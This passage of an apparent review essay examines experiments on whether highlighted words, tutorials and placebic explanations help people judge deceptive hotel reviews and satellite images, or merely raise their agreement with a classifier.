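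Every photograph in Experiment 5 contained one restaurant. People clicked until they found it, and a buzzer sounded after each wrong click. One group took 5.4 seconds to find the restaurant with shading and 9.7 seconds with no marks. Another group took 5.2 seconds with shading and 7.4 seconds with boxes. People also found restaurants faster when the network was more confident of the right spot, and this link was strongest with shading, so they were evidently using the degrees of red.

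In Experiment 6, people could miss a restaurant, because a third of the photographs contained none and they could press a button to say so. They found 70.7% of the restaurants with shading, 62.8% with boxes and 43.9% unaided. Shading also made them nearly two seconds slower to reject a photograph without one. The authors say it isn't clear how to weigh this extra time against the restaurants found. The extra time could matter a good deal to a radiologist, because most screening images contain no cancer.

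The study also let Kneusel and Mozer check whether marks make people miss unmarked targets. About a quarter of the restaurants had no box because the network's confidence was below 0.5. People found these about as often with boxes on the photograph as without, which surprised Kneusel and Mozer, given the medical studies. People found more of them with shading than with boxes or no marks, since even low-confidence restaurants had a faint tint.

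In Experiment 7 the buzzer stayed silent until people had submitted an answer, and they could choose only one place, so they could either miss a restaurant or report one that wasn't there. Both kinds of highlighting raised the share of empty photographs in which people reported a restaurant, with no significant difference between them. Both also raised the share of restaurants people found, and shading raised it more than boxes did.

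| Measure | No marks | Boxes | Shading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong clicks per photograph (Experiment 5) | 7.6 | 6.1 | 3.6 |
| Restaurants found (Experiment 6) | 43.9% | 62.8% | 70.7% |
| Time to reject an empty photograph (Experiment 6) | 9.4 s | 9.6 s | 11.3 s |
| Restaurants found (Experiment 7) | 18% | 29% | 34% |
| Average d′ per person (Experiment 7) | 2.07 | 2.45 | 2.60 |

The d′ in the last row combines the restaurants found with the false alarms. Both kinds of highlighting clearly improved it. The advantage of shading over boxes was marginal: p was 0.057, just above the usual 0.05 threshold, and fell to 0.045 under a different way of smoothing the data. Each person saw only four empty photographs per condition, so the individual scores are rough. Kneusel and Mozer suspect that the experiment was too small and expect a larger one to give a firmer result, which is plausible but unconfirmed.

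In the satellite experiments, shading and boxes differed in more than grading. A box has a hard outline and leaves low-confidence places blank, while a tint changes the photograph itself. Any of these differences could explain the advantage of shading. A study by Cunningham and colleagues (2016) helps a little to separate them. As Kneusel and Mozer describe it, participants searched clusters of coloured dots with rings drawn around them, and shaded rings worked better than rings that were either present or absent. Grading can therefore help even when the mark is separate from the thing it marks, as the colour behind a word is.

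Marks of either kind helped these novices search, and grading added a smaller benefit in almost every comparison. None of the participants was an expert at reading satellite images, so the study doesn't show how much experts would gain.

### From finding a target to judging a review

Someone searching for a 2 can see at once whether a dark digit is one, so a false mark wastes only a glance. Highlighting "Chicago" in a review likewise draws the reader's eye to the word, but the reader still can't tell from it whether the review is fake, because genuine guests and paid writers both use it.

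Some reading is a search, such as checking whether a hotel review mentions breakfast or whether a contract allows early termination. One sentence can contain the answer, and marking that sentence saves time. The findings on pictures should apply fairly well to such tasks, including the drawbacks. A reader who relies on the marks could miss an unmarked mention of breakfast. When the question is whether a hotel review is fake, there is usually no single sentence that contains the answer.

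The two tasks also differ in how the parts determine the whole. A photograph contains a restaurant if any one place in it does, so it is efficient to check the darkest region first and stop once a restaurant is found. A linear model's output is a sum over all the words, so a reader who checks only the darkest word has seen just one term of that sum.

The shades in the two displays also measure different things. Deep red on a satellite photograph means that the network predicts a restaurant at that spot, which is what the person wants to know. Soft highlighting would therefore be closer to the predicted label than to the unsigned heatmap on Lai and Tan's spectrum from human agency to automation. Dark blue on a word does not predict an answer. Kneusel and Mozer show that people can use graded answers, but this does not establish that people can use graded emphasis from which the designer has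 removed the answer.

The circle on the chest X-ray is a better precedent for the unsigned heatmap, because it also gave no answer and still raised the residents' scores. It is probably the strongest support from research on search for the view that highlights guide attention. Circles can also help people recognise what they have already looked at. Krupinski and colleagues cite earlier work in which radiologists had looked long and directly at about 65% of the tumours they missed, but had not recognised them. They gazed at the regions with missed tumours for 2.44 seconds on average, against 0.51 seconds for regions without a tumour. When a computer then circled the spots where they had lingered, they found more tumours and raised fewer false alarms.

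So a mark can improve a judgement about something a person has already seen. But the radiologists had learned what tumours look like, and a second look let them apply that knowledge again. Readers of hotel reviews have little comparable knowledge, and some of what they believe about liars is wrong. They also need less help finding the words. The restaurant could be in any of about a hundred places in a photograph, and people gave up on empty photographs after roughly ten seconds. Most people can read a whole hotel review of average length in less than a minute.

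Marks can also make judgement worse. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* (2023) separates a search stage, in which a person finds a possible mass, from a decision stage, in which the person decides whether it is cancer. In one of its experiments, participants were more likely to call a cancer benign when the image had an incorrect mark, even though they had found the mass. The same laboratory saw this effect in some of its other experiments but not all. If the effect is real, incorrect marks can impair the decision as well as the search, and they could also do harm in tasks such as deception detection, which consist almost entirely of the decision.

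Feedback is another difference. In Experiment 7, Kneusel and Mozer used the same photographs and design as in Experiment 6 but removed the buzzer and the chance to try again. The share of restaurants found with shading fell from 70.7% to 34%. The participants were different people, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that much of the earlier success came from testing one shaded place after another and learning immediately which were wrong. Someone reading a hotel review can't test the highlighted words this way.

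In the satellite task, people and the machine were also about equally good. Pooled over all participants, d′ was 1.90 for unaided people and between 1.97 and 2.19 for the network alone, depending on the threshold. People with shading reached 2.70, better than either. Kneusel and Mozer suggest that their strengths were complementary, because the network analysed roofs and car parks in detail while people knew that restaurants tend to be on main roads. On the hotel reviews, if errors are evenly split between genuine and fake reviews, the machine's 87% accuracy corresponds to a d′ of about 2.25 and unaided readers' 51.1% to about 0.05. These readers have almost no skill of their own to add to the machine's, so a large gain in accuracy would have to come from something they learn from the highlights, or from the machine's answer itself.

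## Whether people can use highlighted words without the machine's answer

Lai and Tan tested the uniform highlight and the heatmap on readers who never saw the machine's label. They recruited 80 Mechanical Turk workers for each display. Each worker saw only one display and could take part only once. Every worker labelled 20 reviews as genuine or deceptive, which gave five judgements on each of the 320 test reviews under each display.

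The workers lived in the United States, had completed at least 50 earlier jobs and had an approval rate of at least 99%. They earned five cents per review, plus two cents for each correct answer. A worker who guessed every answer could expect about $1.20, compared with $1.40 for a perfect score, so the bonus gave workers little reason to study the reviews closely. Sessions averaged about 11 minutes.

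Before the test, each worker practised on three reviews from the machine's training data. These had the same display as the later reviews, and workers saw the correct answer after each guess. This practice affects how to interpret the results.

### Marks without an answer

Four groups worked without the predicted label. One saw plain reviews, one saw the uniform highlight and one saw the heatmap. The fourth saw each review with the most similar genuine review and the most similar deceptive review from the training data below it. Lai and Tan told the two highlighting groups in a note that classifiers use the marked words to decide whether a review is genuine. They expected all three kinds of help to raise accuracy, with the heatmap helping more than the uniform highlight and the extra reviews helping least because they take more effort to read.

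The group that saw plain reviews scored 51.1%. Both highlighting groups scored slightly higher, and the differences were statistically significant. The group that saw similar reviews did not do significantly better than the plain group, although its sessions were the longest in the study, averaging 14.4 minutes. The heatmap group had the highest average of the four, but it was well below the 61.9% scored by readers who saw the predicted label without highlights.

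The graded shades had no clear advantage over the single colour (p = 0.335). Lai and Tan count this as a rejection of their hypothesis, but the evidence is too weak for that. With 1,600 judgements in each condition, the difference between two groups has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points, so the experiment would probably have missed a real advantage of two or three points, though it does make a large one unlikely. Grading also gave only a modest extra benefit in Kneusel and Mozer's picture searches, where the shades carried information about the answer.

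Unsigned highlights don't show which label a word supports, so readers must have learned this elsewhere to get the small gain from highlighting. Lai and Tan think they learned it from the three practice reviews, one of which was deceptive and had many highlighted instances of "my". One participant reported noticing that the practice review with the most "My's" and "I's" was deceptive, and then trying to match that pattern. Lai and Tan conclude that the gain might not have occurred without the practice reviews.

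A single borrowed rule of this kind would produce about the right size of effect. Suppose that the rule applies to a share f of the reviews and is right on a share q of those, and that the reader guesses on the rest. The reader's accuracy is then

0.5 + f(q − 0.5)

If "my" determines the judgement in 40% of reviews and that judgement is correct in 65% of those (both numbers are invented), accuracy rises from 50% to 56%.

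The practice reviews can't be the whole explanation, however. The group with plain reviews also practised on three reviews and learned the correct answers, but its accuracy stayed close to chance. The marks apparently helped people notice "my" in the practice review, or find it again later, or both. This gives some support to the view that highlights guide attention. But all the highlighting groups had marks during both practice and test, so the experiment can't show whether the marks helped during practice, the test or both. A group that saw highlights without practice would have tested Lai and Tan's suspicion directly, but the experiment didn't include one.

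In the two highlighting groups, workers who said in the exit survey that the highlights were useful did not outperform the others.

### Teaching people the words first

If three practice reviews could produce a small gain, a proper lesson might produce a larger one. Lai and colleagues designed two kinds of tutorials to teach people the classifier's patterns before the test.

The first was a list of six guidelines they took from research on the hotel reviews. According to the guidelines, deceptive reviews focus on things outside the hotel, such as a husband or a business trip, and contain more verbs, superlatives and strong emotion. Genuine reviews contain more concrete language, especially about space ("small", "bathroom", "location"). Readers had to keep the list on the screen for at least 30 seconds.

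The other kind was a series of ten reviews from the training data. Readers guessed the label of each review, then saw the correct label, the machine's label and the signed highlights, with a sentence listing the words that pointed to each label. The machine happened to have classified all ten reviews correctly.

Lai and colleagues chose the ten reviews in three ways. The first was random selection. The second, which Ribeiro and colleagues had devised along with LIME, picks reviews whose highlighted words together cover as much as possible of what influences the model's predictions. Lai and colleagues devised the third, drawing on research about learning by spaced repetition. It counted a word as covered only if it was highlighted in two reviews at least three places apart, so that readers would see the important words again after a pause.

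Sixteen engineering graduate students tried the tutorials first, in person, and thought aloud while they judged reviews. All eight students who had read the guidelines remembered a couple of rules and applied them. Of the twelve who had studied examples, seven memorised words or matched patterns. One recited that "my husband", "I" and "Chicago" were deceptive. A few worked out theories close to the guidelines by themselves, such as that a fake review has nothing specific to offer. Others came up with theories that weren't in the tutorial, such as that nobody would bother to write a genuine review of more than five lines.

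Lai and colleagues ran the main experiments online, with new workers each time, and registered their hypotheses in advance. In the first, 480 people each judged 20 reviews with no highlights or other help during the test. One of the six groups had no tutorial. Of the other five, one had the guidelines, three each had a different set of examples, and one had the guidelines together with the spaced examples.

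Participants were about 60% accurate after a tutorial, and every tutorial group had a higher average than the group without one. After correction for multiple comparisons, only the gains from the guidelines (p = 0.018) and the random examples (p = 0.007) were significant. Carefully selected examples had no detectable benefit over random ones, and combining guidelines with examples was no better than using either alone.

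People can therefore learn something about fake reviews from a linear model and use it after the highlights are gone. This is evidence against the claim that highlighting a word tells people nothing they can use, though these highlights also showed which label each word favored and came with correct answers. The guidelines, which contained no highlighted reviews, worked about as well.

People's opinions of the help were again a poor measure of how much it helped them. Almost three quarters of those who had a tutorial called it useful, as did 90% of those given both guidelines and examples. Yet this second group was not reliably more accurate than the group with no tutorial (p = 0.10).

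### Red and green against blue

In their second experiment, Lai and colleagues gave everyone the combined tutorial and varied the help available during the test. The marks might have helped Lai and Tan's readers by teaching them what to look for or by guiding them as they made each judgement. This experiment separates the two effects, because everyone had the lesson but only some had marks during the test.

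Unsigned highlights in shades of blue made no detectable difference to people who had already had the tutorial (p = 0.67 against no help). Signed highlights in red and green raised accuracy from about 60% to about 70%, which was significantly higher than with either no help or blue highlights (p < 0.001 for both). Adding the predicted label to the signed highlights did not significantly improve accuracy further.

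The result for the blue marks doesn't fit the attention view well. These readers knew more about the cue words than Lai and Tan's did, so a mark on "my" should have been more useful to them. Perhaps people who have learned to look for "my" can easily find it in such a short text without a mark. Or perhaps the readers had forgotten which answer most of the words suggested. Participants who took part in person complained that they couldn't keep all the rules in mind, and a blue mark shows only that a word matters, not which answer it suggests.

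Red and green marks supply it, but they also let readers count colours instead of reading, as Lai and Tan had feared. The accuracy figures can't rule out that people did so. The machine was right on 86.3% of the reviews, so a reader who gives the machine's answer on a share r of them, equally often when it is right and when it is wrong, has an accuracy of

0.863r + 0.137(1 − r)

For r = 0.78 this is about 70%, so someone who read the machine's answer off the colours about four times in five, without understanding the review at all, would do as well as the people in the experiment. Lai and colleagues may be right that signed highlights influence readers only weakly, but the lack of a further gain from the label also fits a simpler explanation, that the colours had already revealed most of the information in the label.

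Lai and colleagues also counted how many people did better than the machine on the 20 reviews they were given. In the first experiment, only two of 480 did. In the second, 26 of the 320 people who had signed highlights, with or without the label, did (8.1%). The researchers take this as a sign that people and machines together could outperform machines alone. But on a test of only 20 reviews, a reader with a true accuracy of 70% would beat a machine with 86.3% about 7% of the time by luck, if their errors were independent.

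### Why the more accurate model helped less

BERT classified 90.9% of the test reviews correctly, against 86.3% for the support vector machine, so BERT's highlights might be more helpful. In a third experiment, again with 480 people, Lai and colleagues compared the support vector machine's signed highlights with two kinds from BERT, one based on unsigned attention scores and the other on signed scores from LIME. Half the participants in each group first studied ten examples with the same kind of highlights.

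People did best with the support vector machine's highlights, followed by BERT's highlights based on LIME and then those based on attention scores. Training helped with all three, and all these differences were significant. With training and the support vector machine's highlights, accuracy again reached about 70%.

The poor result for attention scores is understandable, since those marks don't indicate which answer a word supports. It doesn't show that attention scores choose worse words than the other methods, because the experiment didn't test a version of the support vector machine's highlights that also lacked this information.

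LIME's marks were signed, so something else must explain their disadvantage. Lai and colleagues attribute it to the model's greater complexity, and cite earlier work that found explanations of deep learning models less consistent than those of simple ones. LIME's scores vary from review to review, unlike a linear model's weights. A word that was red in the tutorial could therefore be pale or green in the test, and someone who had memorised its colour would be worse prepared.

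If readers had recovered BERT's answer as often as they recovered the simpler model's, about 78% of the time, they would have scored between 72% and 73% by the previous formula. They actually scored lower than with the simpler model. This also suggests that BERT's highlights conveyed its answers less well, by enough to cancel out its greater accuracy. So a designer can't judge highlights by the accuracy of the model behind them.

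### Learning what a model responds to

All of these readers were trying to tell fake reviews from genuine ones. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) used the same hotel reviews to test whether highlights teach people about the classifier itself. Participants had to guess the classifier's label, whether or not it was correct. After each guess, they had up to three minutes to edit the review so that the classifier became less confident in its label or changed it.

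The edits could not change the guest's experience, so participants could replace "My husband and I" with "We" but could not invent a complaint about rude staff. While they typed, the screen kept updating the classifier's label and confidence, which let them test a hunch within seconds. In a 90-minute session, each participant worked on 20 training reviews and 10 test reviews, with a test review after every two training reviews so that they had little time to forget. Highlights appeared only with the training reviews, and only after the participant had guessed. Participants earned $20, plus ten cents for each correct guess and twenty cents for each label they changed.

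Arora and colleagues divided the 173 participants into seven groups of about 25. Two groups worked with a logistic regression, another linear model with one weight per word, which was 87.8% accurate. One of these groups saw highlights based on the weights and the other saw none. The other five groups worked with BERT. Besides LIME, they tried integrated gradients, which scores words by following the model's output along a path from a blank input to the actual review.

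They also tried a less direct method, training a linear model to imitate BERT's labels on about 13,700 further hotel reviews from TripAdvisor. The linear model matched BERT on 88.2% of them. Two groups saw highlights from the linear model, and one of these also had a list of the 20 words with the largest weights for each class.

| Model and highlights in training | Correct guesses of the model's label | Fall in confidence on test reviews (points) | Test reviews with label changed |
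|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, none | 53.1% | 5.9 | 15.0% |
| Linear, weights | 54.5% | 8.9 | 16.0% |
| BERT, none | 57.1% | 9.2 | 12.4% |
| BERT, LIME | 56.4% | 6.1 | 7.7% |
| BERT, integrated gradients | 56.6% | 10.4 | 13.6% |
| BERT, linear imitation | 60.5% | 14.9 | 21.3% |
| BERT, linear imitation and word lists | 55.7% | 23.6 | 31.6% |

No kind of highlight reliably improved the guesses, not even for the linear model, whose weights describe it exactly. Every group guessed only a little better than chance. Arora and colleagues consider this a stronger negative result than earlier ones because their participants could experiment with the model as well as look at it. Each participant saw the model's response to about 225 different texts.

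The results for edits are more encouraging. During training, edits by people who could see the linear model's weights lowered its confidence by 21.3 points on average, compared with 8.0 points for those who couldn't. On the test reviews, which had no highlights, the gap shrank to 3 points, and even that may not be real. The paper's text reports it as significant at the 0.05 level, but its table of estimates marks it only at the 0.1 level, with a 95% interval from −0.2 to 6.0 points.

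LIME and integrated gradients had no reliable effect on the test reviews when the model was BERT. The highlights from the linear imitation of BERT may have helped, and the word lists clearly did. People who had studied the lists changed BERT's label on 31.6% of the test reviews, compared with 12.4% for people given no explanation. About one edit in five involved a listed word, including on the test reviews, when people could no longer see the lists.

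That group was no better than the others at guessing BERT's label, which requires adding up all the words, most of them unmarked. To lower a score, an editor only needs to know the direction of one heavily weighted word. In the invented Chicago review from earlier, deleting "my" takes the score from +0.2 to −0.6 and changes the label, and the editor can do this without knowing the original score. Arora and colleagues similarly suggest that people may pick up a few associations without grasping how the model combines them.

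Participants also concentrated their edits on the highlighted words. In most groups, the most strongly highlighted fifth of the words received around 40% of the edits, compared with the roughly 20% expected if participants had chosen words evenly. Highlights can attract this attention whether or not the words are worth attending to. LIME's highlights drew edits as well as any others, but those edits lowered BERT's confidence less than edits to words highlighted by integrated gradients or the linear imitation.

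Arora and colleagues didn't ask anyone to judge whether a review was really fake, so their results are only indirectly relevant to the hotel task. But like Lai and colleagues, they found that word scores from a linear model were more useful to people than LIME's scores for BERT.

### What readers say they prefer

Naveed and colleagues compared highlighted words with written explanations they generated with ChatGPT. They recruited 192 online shoppers through Prolific, a website for paid research, and kept the 166 who passed every attention check. Each participant read six product reviews, spending at least two minutes on each, and saw both explanations of the machine's verdict together.

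The highlights in this experiment were red and green, in graded strengths. They came from layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that traces a neural network's output back through its layers and assigns each word a share of that output. The written explanations were short lists of reasons, for example that the reviewer had told two conflicting stories about who the gift was for.

After each review, participants answered 13 questions comparing the highlighting with the written explanation on six qualities. Answers ran from −2 (highlighting much better) to +2 (written explanation much better). On average, participants rated the written explanations better on all six qualities, with scores of 1.33 for satisfaction, 1.31 for ease of understanding, 1.22 for trust, 1.20 for help with the decision, 1.04 for persuasiveness and 0.83 for low mental effort.

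These differences are large, but they probably amount to fewer than six separate findings, because people's answers overlapped heavily on every quality except mental effort. Their answers on satisfaction and ease of understanding correlated at 0.99. Naveed and colleagues suspect a halo effect, in which a general liking for one explanation affects every answer about it.

In their comments, participants called the highlighting confusing, arbitrary and hard to follow. One couldn't see what connected all the marked words. Several wanted fewer marks, or a short note beside each on why the word mattered. A few liked the highlights because they were quick to take in. Participants also complained about the written explanations, mainly that they were long and repetitive, and some suggested combining brief reasons with a few well-chosen marks.

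The complaints about highlighting resemble those of the students who had studied Lai and colleagues' examples. In both cases the highlighting showed which answer each word supported, but that evidently doesn't satisfy people who want to know why.

It is harder to say how much of the preference is due to the form of explanation, because the two explanations came from different classifiers. ChatGPT had classified all six reviews correctly and had been told to make its explanation convincing and trustworthy. The highlighted review that Naveed and colleagues print as an example has no capital letters or punctuation, which would make any text harder to follow.

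More importantly, the experiment did not measure accuracy. Participants never had to label a review themselves. The score for help with the decision was based on asking them whether an explanation helped them make a better decision and feel more confident, and people can be wrong about both. Naveed and colleagues say they studied only perceptions and leave decision accuracy to future research. This matters because the tutorial that people praised most in Lai and colleagues' study had no reliable effect on their accuracy.

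It would be difficult to test people's accuracy with written explanations but without the machine's answer. A designer can hide which label a highlighted word supports by colouring every highlight blue, but there is no similar way to hide which label a written explanation supports. For example, anyone who reads that the reviewer contradicts herself knows which label that supports.

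## Whether highlights raise agreement by their content or by their presence

When readers can see the predicted label, they don't have to work out which answer a highlighted word supports. They can follow the prediction, and highlights may affect how often they do. Lai and Tan showed the label to five more groups of workers, who did the same task as the groups that didn't see it.

Readers who saw only the label were right on 61.9% of the reviews, compared with 51.1% for readers with no help. Accuracy was 69.7% for readers who saw the label with two similar reviews, and 72.5% for those who saw it with the heatmap. Another group saw the label without an explanation, plus a sentence giving the machine's accuracy as about 87%, and scored 74.6%. This group also had the shortest sessions, averaging 8.3 minutes, which suggests that some of its members relied on the label and read less.

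Lai and Tan regard adding a heatmap to the label as gentler than adding an accuracy statement. Whether it is gentler depends on why the heatmap worked. It may have helped readers judge whether the label was right, or it may have made the label look well founded regardless of which words were highlighted.

### Shading words at random

The fifth group saw the label with a heatmap that shaded the same number of words as the real one, but randomly chosen words. These readers agreed with the machine on 73.4% of the reviews, compared with 78.7% for readers who saw the real heatmap (p < 0.001). Both groups agreed with it more often than readers who saw only the label. Shading therefore raised agreement even when the words were chosen at random, and raised it further when it reflected the weights.

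To compare the two effects, one needs the agreement of readers who saw only the label. Their accuracy puts limits on it. Subtracting the earlier formula for accuracy from the one for agreement gives

agreement − accuracy = (1 − m)(2o − 1)

where m is the machine's accuracy and o is the share of its wrong answers that the reader follows. With m = 0.87, the two can't differ by more than 13 points. If these readers followed right and wrong answers equally often, their agreement was about 66%. If they followed anywhere from 50% to 80% of the wrong answers, it was between about 62% and 70%.

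On the middle estimate, random shading added about 7 points of agreement, and the choice of which words to shade added another 5. The presence of shading would then account for slightly more than half of the heatmap's effect, though the share could plausibly be from about 40% to 70%.

Lai and Tan interpret the real heatmap's advantage as a sign that people can get valuable information from the weights, beyond a placebo effect. That is possible, but the real highlights may also just have looked more sensible. Random highlights often fall on words such as "the" and "was", whereas the words with the largest weights include "luxury", "husband" and "bathroom". Seeing such words highlighted might make a label more convincing even to a reader who has learned nothing about whether it is correct.

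### What the extra agreement did for accuracy

If the real marks informed readers, they should have helped them follow right answers and reject wrong ones. The published figures allow a rough check. (What follows is a calculation from them, not a result that Lai and Tan report.) Suppose that readers with the real heatmap agreed with the machine 78.7% of the time, regardless of whether it was right. Their accuracy would be

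0.787 × 0.87 + 0.213 × 0.13 ≈ 71.2%

They actually scored 72.5%. The difference is about 20 of the 1,600 judgements in that condition, so almost all of their accuracy would have come from agreeing with an accurate machine, whether or not they could tell when it was wrong.

The same two figures also give separate rates for right and wrong answers. Adding and subtracting the formulas for accuracy and agreement gives

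share of right answers followed = (0.787 + 0.725 − 0.13) / (2 × 0.87) ≈ 79%

share of wrong answers followed = 0.5 + (0.787 − 0.725) / (2 × 0.13) ≈ 74%

These readers followed nearly three quarters of the machine's mistakes. The gap of five or six points is in the expected direction, but the machine was wrong on only about 42 reviews, which yielded about 210 judgements. The standard error of the gap is therefore about three points, even if we treat every judgement as independent.

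This fits Lai and Tan's own comparison. In all five groups with a label, people followed the label more often when it was right than when it was wrong, but the gap was statistically significant only in the group that saw the 87% statement (p < 0.001) and, oddly, the group that saw the random heatmap (p = 0.015). It was not significant in the group that saw the real heatmap.

It is safest to conclude only that the real heatmap made people agree more and did not detectably help them tell the machine's right answers from its wrong ones. The results don't establish that random marks made people more discerning. Under a simple test, p = 0.015 corresponds to a gap of about eight points, which can't be distinguished from a gap of five or six in samples of this size.

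The exit survey suggests something similar. Readers reported whether the hints, which included the machine's prediction, had influenced their decisions. In the random heatmap group, people who found the hints useful were significantly more accurate than those who didn't. The random shading can hardly have taught them anything about the reviews, so they probably did better because they followed the machine's prediction more.

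### Stating the machine's accuracy

Lai and Tan then tested how much attention people pay to the stated accuracy. They kept the machine's answers the same but told other workers that it was about 70%, 60% or 50% accurate. These statements were false, and Lai and Tan do not recommend them for real use.

People paid little attention to the machine's stated accuracy, and their agreement with it fell only slightly as that figure fell. Even readers who were told that the machine was 50% accurate agreed with it more often than readers who had no accuracy figure, and they were more accurate as a result. With two possible labels, 50% accuracy is no better than chance, so anyone who believed the figure should have given the machine's label no weight.

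Another version added "which means that it is correct 5 out of 10 times" to the sentence. This lowered agreement by about 10% (p < 0.001) and accuracy by about 7% (p = 0.003) compared with the plain 50% statement. Neither measure differed significantly from its level with the label alone. Lai and Tan connect this to numeracy research showing that many people, including doctors, struggle to act on percentages and do better with counts.

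If both falls are in percentage points, the fall in agreement would by itself cause about the loss of accuracy that was seen. When the machine is 87% accurate and a reader is equally likely to follow its right and wrong answers, each one-point fall in agreement lowers accuracy by 0.74 points, so a 10-point fall lowers it by about 7. People became less accurate with the clearer statement because they believed it and it was false.

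The "5 out of 10" wording also counts against the simplest version of the presence effect, in which any added detail makes people agree more, because it was longer than the plain version and lowered agreement. Detail seems able to give a label more authority when readers don't know how to use it, and less when they see what it means. But the clearer wording only cancelled the effect of the statement. Readers still took the label into account, although they should have ignored it if the machine were guessing.

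### Reasons that contain no information

A 1978 experiment by Langer, Blank and Chanowitz found a similar effect between people. A researcher asked people at a library copying machine to let her go first. When she wanted to copy five pages and gave no reason, 60% agreed. When she said she was in a rush, 94% agreed. When she said she had to make copies, which is no reason, 93% still agreed. When she asked to copy twenty pages, a larger favour, the quality of the reason mattered more.

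An explanation like this, which has the form of a reason but gives no information, is called placebic. *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) reports a test of such explanations in a mock nutrition app. Thirty people, in three groups of ten, used the app to plan meals for a fictional mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. For lunch the app recommended a salad and offered two alternatives. One group saw no explanations. Another saw real explanations, with information such as calorie counts and the system's certainty. The third saw placebic explanations, such as that the app needed the mother's details "because they are necessary for the algorithm".

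Nobody without explanations chose the salad, but four people with placebic explanations and four with real ones did. Two of the ten people without explanations agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with nine of ten with placebic explanations and all ten with real ones.

Because the groups were so small, Eiband and colleagues described the results without running statistical tests. Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.09 for a difference of none against four out of ten, so chance could explain it. The placebic explanations also had some content. One included a promise that the user would get the best result with the recommended meal "since it was calculated by the algorithm". The reason is circular, but the group without explanations never saw the promise, and the people who chose the salad said they wanted the best result.

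Eiband and colleagues' recommendation on method has lasted better. They argue that an experiment on explanations should include a placebic group as well as a group with no explanation, because otherwise nobody can tell whether an effect comes from the content. Lai and Tan's random heatmap served as this control for highlights, although it isn't strictly placebic, because instead of adding no information it marks the wrong words as important and so misinforms the reader about the model.

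### When people notice bad explanations

Random highlighting had a different effect in a task that people can do well alone. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019) asked people to sort tweets into offensive and inoffensive, first alone and then again with a classifier's labels. The classifier was 97%, 76% or 3% accurate, depending on the group. Some participants saw the four most decisive words of each tweet highlighted, some saw four random words highlighted, and some saw only the label. The analysis covered 286 people in nine groups.

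The accuracy of the classifier affected trust more than the highlights did. Random highlights lowered trust with both the 76% and the 97% classifier, while real highlights lowered it only with the 97% classifier. Papenmeier and colleagues measured trust with a questionnaire and by counting changed answers, and the two measures did not always match. Their results are therefore not directly comparable with Lai and Tan's agreement rates, but they do not support the idea that highlights raise agreement regardless of their content.

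Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the contrast. Most people can recognise offensive words, so marks on four harmless words in a short tweet look like a mistake. In a hotel review, even the real marks can look arbitrary, since the model gives large weights to words such as "on" and "that". Readers who can't tell real marks from random ones have little reason to trust the label less when the marks are random.

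Other experiments in which people could check the explanation suggest the same conclusion. *Don't Explain without Verifying Veracity* (2020), an experiment on recognising activities in videos, found that agreement was highest when explanations were accurate, lower when there were none, and lowest when they were poor. Poor explanations led people to reject correct answers. *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them.

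### Newer experiments

Work from 2024 onwards does not repeat the random heatmap on hotel reviews, but several experiments test the broader idea, with mixed results.

Pias, Akter and colleagues (2024), in *The Drawback of Insight*, showed 225 people blurred photographs with a label from a simulated classifier. The placebic explanation said that an object was a trophy "because it looks like a trophy", and the meaningful one described its gold-coloured cup and white base. The effect of the explanations depended on the person, and those who were less comfortable with technology, or more prone to anxiety and other unpleasant emotions, agreed with the label more when it came with no explanation. Pias and colleagues do not report that placebic explanations strongly increased agreement overall, although a later paper cites the experiment as evidence that they do.

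In that later paper, *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025), 189 participants learned to choose the best age to claim US Social Security, a state pension. During practice, one group received useful explanations after each answer, such as that a person with a long lifespan should claim later. Another group received placebic explanations, and a third received only the correct answers. On a later test without help, choices were off by an average of 2.52 years after useful explanations, 3.05 after placebic ones and 2.87 after none. Useful explanations clearly beat placebic ones (p = 0.0025), but their advantage over no explanation was uncertain on this measure (p = 0.07).

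Participants were still equally satisfied with the software agent whether its explanations were useful or placebic. The experiment measured learning rather than agreement, so it doesn't contradict Lai and Tan. It suggests that placebic explanations can satisfy people without teaching them anything.

Adding an explanation does not always make people rely on the machine. In *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026), people chose between their own estimate of a house's price and an AI system's. Scores for the importance of each feature, the closest equivalent to highlighted words, made them no more likely to choose the system's estimate than no explanation did. The only kind of explanation that had an effect was a counterfactual that used ranges of values to describe how the input would have to change for the output to change. In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), full explanations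 of a software agent's decisions lowered trust compared with no explanation, perhaps because they were too long or complex.

Studies that find a positive effect often don't show whether the explanations' content or their mere presence caused it. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) reports that rules, pictures and prose all increased self-reported trust in a system for optimisation tasks. A placebic version would have shown whether people were responding to the explanations' content. In *The explanation makes sense* (2026), people labelling news articles had about three times the odds of ending up agreeing with an AI system when its explanations were detailed rather than brief, although their confidence did not change. Detailed explanations contain more information as well as more words, so this comparison cannot separate the effects of the two either.

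*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of forecasts of household electricity use that included a placebic control. Written explanations made the judges more confident but no more accurate, and comparison with the control indicated that the rise in confidence came from the presence of text rather than its content. But the judges were language models standing in for human readers, so the result is at best a reason to run the same test on people.

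These experiments and the random heatmap make it unlikely that highlights always raise agreement just by being present. Meaningless detail seems most likely to raise agreement when people can't judge the answer or the explanation for themselves, as with the hotel reviews, though no single experiment has directly varied people's ability to judge.

### Following a better judge

Agreeing more with the machine is reasonable when the machine is the better judge. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) sets this out with a model that distinguishes between how much advice people take and how well they tell good advice from bad. Only cases where the person and the machine disagree matter, because otherwise there is no answer to switch. Switching to the machine's answer helps when the machine is right and hurts when it is wrong.

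Suppose a reader is right on 51.1% of reviews, a machine is right on 87%, and their errors are independent. Then only the machine is right on 0.489 × 0.87 ≈ 42.5% of reviews, and only the reader is right on 0.511 × 0.13 ≈ 6.6%. When they disagree, the machine is therefore right more than six times as often as the reader, so a reader who can't spot its mistakes does best to switch to its answer every time.

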